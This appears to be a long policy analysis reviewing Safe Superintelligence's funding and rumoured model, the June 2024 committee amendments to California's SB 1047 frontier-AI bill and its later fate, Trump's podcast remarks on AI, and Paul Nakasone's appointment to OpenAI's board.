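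The safest reading is that SSI had raised $3 billion before the partnership and will have raised about $8 billion if Nvidia invests the full $5 billion reported. The $7 billion figure might leave out the first round, count only part of Nvidia's money, or include another investment that SSI hasn't announced. The $32 billion valuation dates from 2025, so it is weak evidence of the price Nvidia paid.

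### The model that investors expected

In early August 2026 Gavin Baker, whose firm Atreides Management had invested in SSI, said on a podcast that SSI planned to release its first model that month. On 25 August Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that he had just received access to a new model, which he didn't name, and that it would be the most important release of the year. According to 机器之心, the AI commentator Andrew Curran then passed on what he called an unverified rumour that a laboratory outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning. Readers concluded from these hints that the unnamed model was SSI's.

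Globes reported the next day that Baker expected a launch by early the following week. It described the supposed breakthrough as a model that would update its weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, while it read. An ordinary language model's weights stay fixed after training, so it can draw on a document during a conversation but doesn't permanently learn it. Earlier attempts to update weights this way had caused models to lose knowledge or safety restraints, but unnamed experts believed that SSI had solved the problem.

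The evidence for all of this is thin. Baker and Casado both work for firms that profit if SSI becomes more valuable. A University of Toronto researcher claimed to have used a model with knowledge of everything he had written in 15 years, but he attributed it only to an anonymous company. Nobody published a test, and SSI did not confirm any of it. People may have found it believable because it would suit the eager student that Sutskever had described.

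There is no public sign that SSI released a model that week or in the following three months. Mowshowitz's 19 November list of the latest models included ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google but none from SSI. FutureSearch had given an 8% chance that SSI would release or announce anything in 2026, and a 42% chance that nothing public would appear by the end of 2028. SSI may have done private testing, as some of the experts cited by Globes claimed. That would technically keep its promise to sell nothing, but it would also be a small, unaccountable form of gradual release from which only investors and friends could learn.

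The episode gives some support to the 2024 worry about secrecy. SSI said nothing, and within a day people had credited it with solving one of the main problems in AI. It is unknown whether any rival sped up as a result. Globes also reported that some of SSI's investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. It named no source, but such pressure would be unsurprising after two years without revenue. At the launch, GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?* had told readers not to expect a ChatGPT competitor from SSI, but by August 2026 Globes was describing the company's future model as a rival to GPT and Claude.

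SSI has so far avoided competing to sell AI, which is an achievement for a company that investors value so highly. But it has been competing to build superintelligence since it was founded, and it now depends on some of the same suppliers and investors as its competitors.

| Promise in June 2024 | Record up to early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| No product before a safe superintelligence | No known release or sales. Sutskever said in November 2025 that the plan might change. |
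| Insulation from short-term commercial pressures | No customers, but Globes reported pressure from investors for a product. |
| No distraction by management overhead | Gross left in June 2025, and Sutskever became chief executive while still leading the research. |
| A lean team | Just over 50 employees in August 2026. |
| Scaling in peace | Two quiet years of research, interrupted by Meta's takeover attempt. The tenfold expansion began with the Nvidia deal. |
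| Safety always ahead of capabilities | Outsiders cannot check, because SSI has published no measure or results. |

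## What changed in SB 1047 and in US AI policy that week?

On 18 June 2024, the day before SSI's launch, the California State Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection voted on Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which would have required large AI developers to write down how they would test their models and send the state a copy. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, had introduced the bill in February, and the Senate had passed it in May by 32 votes to one. The committee rewrote much of it. Wiener accepted the changes, and the committee approved the amended bill by eight votes to none, with three members not voting, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1047*.

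### What the bill asked of developers

The bill applied to "covered models", meaning models whose training compute exceeded 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated that the most advanced models of the day had used about a tenth of that compute, so the bill was aimed at future models.

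Under the bill, before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, build in a way to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to name tests that would give reasonable assurance of safety. The developer had to send a copy to the Frontier Model Division, a state office that the bill would create. Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm", add safeguards, and withhold it if an unreasonable risk remained. Critical harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from serious criminal conduct by a model acting on its own, as well as other harms of similar gravity.

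Developers had to certify their compliance every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The state attorney general could sue violators. Fines could reach 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

Wiener told the committee that he had rejected requests to require a government licence, to hold developers liable even when they had acted reasonably, and to let private citizens sue. He called the result "light touch". The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, preferred the word "reasonable", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024).

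The bill's pre-training duties applied whether or not the developer meant to release anything. SSI has an office in Palo Alto, so having no products would not have exempted it if it trained a large enough model. It would have had to say in advance which tests would count as evidence of safety, and its founders had not named any.

### The limited duty exemption

The most disputed amendment removed the limited duty exemption. This clause spared developers most of these duties for any covered model they certified as lacking hazardous capabilities, roughly the abilities needed to cause a critical harm. The exemption appears in the 5 June version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

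A developer could claim the exemption before training. It first compared the planned model with one that seemed safe. This could be a model outside the bill's scope that "manifestly" lacked hazardous capabilities, or a covered model that already had an exemption. The developer had to expect the new model to do worse on every relevant benchmark and to be no more capable overall. It then sent the Frontier Model Division a certificate explaining its reasons, under penalty of perjury. A developer that made an honest mistake still complied with the law if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it had met the ordinary requirements.

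A developer that could not make this forecast could instead carry out the duties that applied before training, train the model, test it, and then claim the exemption. The leading developers would probably have needed to do this, since they would have had no stronger model to compare theirs with. Once one of them had shown that its model was harmless, weaker models could qualify by comparison, so the leading developers would have borne most of the cost of testing.

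The California Chamber of Commerce called the arrangement a "catch-22". It argued that developers have to train a model to find out what it can do, but that the bill would not let them train it until they had decided whether it qualified. On this reading, the bill would stop anyone from training frontier models.

Mowshowitz replied that the exemption was optional and could only make the bill easier to comply with. The bill's text supports him. It provided that a developer "may" determine whether a model qualifies, and it set out what a developer without an exemption had to do before training, which would have been pointless if such a developer could not train. The Chamber had a better case on the narrower point that a certificate about a model that doesn't exist yet is a forecast, which few executives would want to sign under penalty of perjury. But signing was optional, and the clause on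 honest mistakes dealt with much of that risk.

Mowshowitz blamed the Chamber's lobbying for the removal, but the committee's staff gave another reason in their analysis. The bill assumed that models above a certain size were inherently risky, so the staff thought it made little sense to exempt some of them completely. Their objection has some merit, because developers would have certified their own models and could then have skipped even the security measures. The committee could have addressed this by having auditors check the certificates, which would have kept the exemption for harmless models.

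After the removal, the Chamber's representative, Ronak Daylami, remained strongly opposed. She told the hearing that the amendments were the most substantial so far but did very little to address the Chamber's main concerns. Legislators had also had little time to study the changes. The committee's vice chair, Joe Patterson, described people gathering outside his office the day before to work out what the amendments did. He said he wanted to hear more from the affected companies, and *Assembly Committee Rollcalls* (2024) shows that he did not vote.

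### A $120 million model

Suppose a company spent $120 million on training compute for a model well behind the frontier. In mid-2024, 10^26 operations cost roughly $100 million, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024), so the company could buy about 1.2 × 10^26 operations. Its model would meet both tests and be a covered model.

Under the 5 June text, if the company found a stronger model that already had an exemption, it could file its certificate, explain why its own model would be weaker, and start training with little more to do. Being behind the frontier was not quite enough, although Mowshowitz summarised the rule that way. If all the leading models had turned out to be hazardous, the company would have had to find a safer model for its comparison or test its own after training.

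After the removal, the same company had to write a protocol, secure the model, build the shutdown capability, assess the risks before release and certify its compliance every year. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, told the committee that such testing took weeks and cost anywhere from hundreds of thousands of dollars to single-digit millions. At $6 million, testing would add 5% to the company's training bill. Security and legal advice would cost extra. Mowshowitz expected the burden to be small, because the company could write its own plan and explain that a model so far behind the leaders needed little testing.

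The company could also wait for cloud prices to fall. If they fell by a fifth, the same training run would cost $96 million and the bill would no longer apply. Mowshowitz had argued earlier in June, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, that the $100 million test restricted the bill to a handful of big companies. That limits the damage from losing the exemption, but as the leading companies spent more, there would be more models that were expensive enough to be covered yet still behind the frontier.

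One opponent at the hearing might have benefited from the clause, which Wiener had agreed to remove a few minutes earlier. A scientist from a San Diego weather-forecasting company admitted that the bill would not cover its current model, but said the company might one day spend $100 million on training a better one. A model that only forecasts weather would have had a good claim to the exemption, since it would do badly on any test of general ability.

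*Thoughts on SB 1047*, a post on LessWrong, also judged that removing the exemption made the bill more costly without improving safety. That is probably right for most of the models concerned, but the removal would have given developers less room to wrongly certify a dangerous model.

### Thresholds, auditors and a new board

The committee also changed the rules for fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data. Under the 5 June text, when one company fine-tuned another's model, the original developer stayed responsible unless the fine-tuning used more than 25% of the original training compute. The committee replaced this share with a fixed 3 × 10^25 operations. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the limit rose slightly, from 2.5 × 10^25. For a model trained with 10^27 operations, it fell from 2.5 × 10^26 to 3 × 10^25, or 3% of the original training compute.

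The staff doubted that even the new figure was right. They cited leaked specifications suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. OpenAI said that a model's behaviour began to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the staff put at about 200,000 tokens, or one part in 65 million of GPT-4's training data. Somebody could therefore make a safe model dangerous with very little fine-tuning and leave the original developer responsible for it.

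This was one reason for giving the Frontier Model Division the power to change both compute thresholds, starting in 2027. The committee put the Division under a new five-member Board of Frontier Models. The governor would appoint three members, one each from the open-source community, the AI industry and academia, subject to the Senate's approval. The two houses of the legislature would choose the other two. From 2028, developers would also need a certificate from an accredited outside auditor before using or releasing a covered model.

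Some amendments loosened the bill's requirements. Developers had to consider official guidance rather than follow it. Those who let anyone download their models only had to be able to shut down the copies they still controlled. Another amendment tightened the bill by prohibiting developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The old text told them to "refrain" from doing so, and after checking a dictionary, the staff worried that this only meant trying not to.

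Dean Ball, who writes about technology policy, feared regulatory capture, in which private interests use a regulator's powers for their own benefit. In Mowshowitz's summary, Ball assumed that people would use the new powers to extract money. If the state accredited only a few auditors, they could charge what they liked. The Division could also lower the compute thresholds to bring more developers under its control.

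Mowshowitz answered the second point with an extreme case. If the Division cut the threshold for covered models from 10^26 operations to 100, every model would meet the compute test, but the bill would still apply only to those that cost more than $100 million to train, a figure the Division had no power to change. A cut could therefore add only models that cost over $100 million to train but used fewer than 10^26 operations, and falling prices would soon make those rare. Raising the threshold could matter more, because the Division could release expensive models that had fallen behind and so restore part of what the exemption had done.

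This reply is convincing for newly trained models but weaker for fine-tuned ones, which had no dollar floor. If the Division had set the fine-tuning threshold close to zero, a company that slightly adjusted a covered model would have taken on the duties of its developer. Mowshowitz agreed that the Division could set this threshold too high or too low, though he expected the courts to throw out an extreme cut. Wiener apparently thought the gap was worth closing, since in August he added a $10 million floor for fine-tuning, according to THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024).

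The $100 million floor does not limit auditors' fees. Mowshowitz thought these would stay low because auditors would only have to check that a developer had followed its own plan, and many ordinary firms could do that check. That seems likely if the state accredited many of those firms, but Ball worried that it would not.

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm co-sponsored the bill, complained that critics could attack any design: a flexible standard as vague, a fixed number as arbitrary, and a number that regulators can update as authoritarian. He was right that legislators have to choose among these faults, but the faults are not necessarily equally bad. Critics had reason to worry about letting an office that did not yet exist decide whom it regulates.

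### What became of the bill

Wiener made further concessions in August 2024. According to *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, he dropped the Frontier Model Division but kept the board, replaced criminal penalties for false statements with civil ones, and let developers specify their tests before release instead of before training. The last change met part of the Chamber's complaint about judging a model before it exists. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, citing concerns about which models it covered. He then convened a group of experts, and Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) treated as a much narrower bill. SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers have to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but they don't have to maintain a means of shutdown.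 Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. In December 2025, however, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though an executive order cannot itself repeal a state law.

### Trump's interview with Logan Paul

In June 2024, Trump, then a presidential candidate, talked about AI for a few minutes on Logan Paul's podcast. He seemed most troubled by deepfakes, which are fake recordings of real people. He had seen an advertisement in which he appeared to promote a product, and it was so convincing that he wondered if he had made it and forgotten. He also imagined a fake video in which the president announced that nuclear missiles would hit another country in about 13 minutes. He said Elon Musk had told him that Russia or China would have no way of knowing it was false.

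Mowshowitz took deepfakes seriously but was less worried by this example, because 13 minutes is long enough to check where a message came from and whether any missiles are in the air. Some danger remains, since frightened people with little time make mistakes, but a government would have evidence besides the video.

Trump thought AI was inevitable and that the United States had to stay ahead of China. He said this would take enormous amounts of electricity and complained that environmental objections were holding the country back. He had just returned from San Francisco, where people in the technology industry had given his campaign $12 million and shown him what AI could do. Mowshowitz suspected they had also got him thinking about electricity.

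He then mentioned people who say that AI "takes over the human race". He called AI powerful and said the country had to be careful with it, and that we would see how it worked out. When the hosts asked about super AI, he said there would be "super duper AI", then described a program that had rewritten one of his speeches in about 15 seconds.

Mowshowitz was pleased that Trump treated an AI takeover as a normal thing to worry about. He also noticed that Trump had not mentioned "wokeness" and had complained about regulation only in connection with electricity. This reading was generous, because Trump attributed the fear of a takeover to other people and proposed nothing to prevent one, whereas he knew what he wanted on electricity and China.

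Trump's policy in office followed the same pattern. On his first day back, in January 2025, he revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. That July he published an action plan subtitled "Winning the Race" and ordered faster permits for data centres. He also ordered federal agencies not to buy AI models that he considered "woke", a subject that had not come up in the interview. He did act on one kind of deepfake, signing a law in May 2025 against publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones.

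### Paul Nakasone joins OpenAI's board

On 13 June 2024, OpenAI announced that Paul Nakasone, a retired army general, was joining its board. Until that February, he had led the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect government networks. OpenAI also gave him a seat on the board's Safety and Security Committee, which makes recommendations to the full board. The company presented his appointment as a sign of its commitment to security.

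Many people on X saw it differently. The internet entrepreneur Kim Dotcom wrote that OpenAI had hired the man in charge of mass surveillance. The account Wall Street Silver told users to assume that the US government now had full control over OpenAI's app, and said it could see no other reason for the appointment.

Others replied that there was an obvious one. A leading AI developer has to protect its model weights and research secrets from theft, and foreign intelligence agencies are likely to try to steal them. Few people know more about such threats than a former head of the NSA. Dan Elton, who made this point, also brought up WannaCry, a destructive computer attack that relied on a tool stolen from the NSA, so the agency's experience evidently had not kept its own secrets safe.

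OpenAI seemed to need help with security. In the same week, the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish thought that someone had hacked the X account of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, because it was advertising a cryptocurrency named after the company. The post stayed up for more than 19 hours. The incident involved a personal account rather than model weights, but it reflected poorly on the company's security habits.

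Mowshowitz mostly welcomed Nakasone's appointment. He acknowledged that OpenAI might have wanted to reassure the public or win government contracts, or that the government might have insisted on someone like Nakasone. He thought government insistence would be good news if the government wanted to protect OpenAI's secrets, and bad news if it wanted to take them.

None of those who suspected government control offered evidence beyond Nakasone's career, and one board seat does not give control of a company. The suspicion about contracts was more plausible, because OpenAI won a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million a year later, although the department also gave contracts to competitors that did not have Nakasone on their boards. The argument that he would improve security was also limited, because a director can press managers to spend money and hire good people but depends on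 them to do it.
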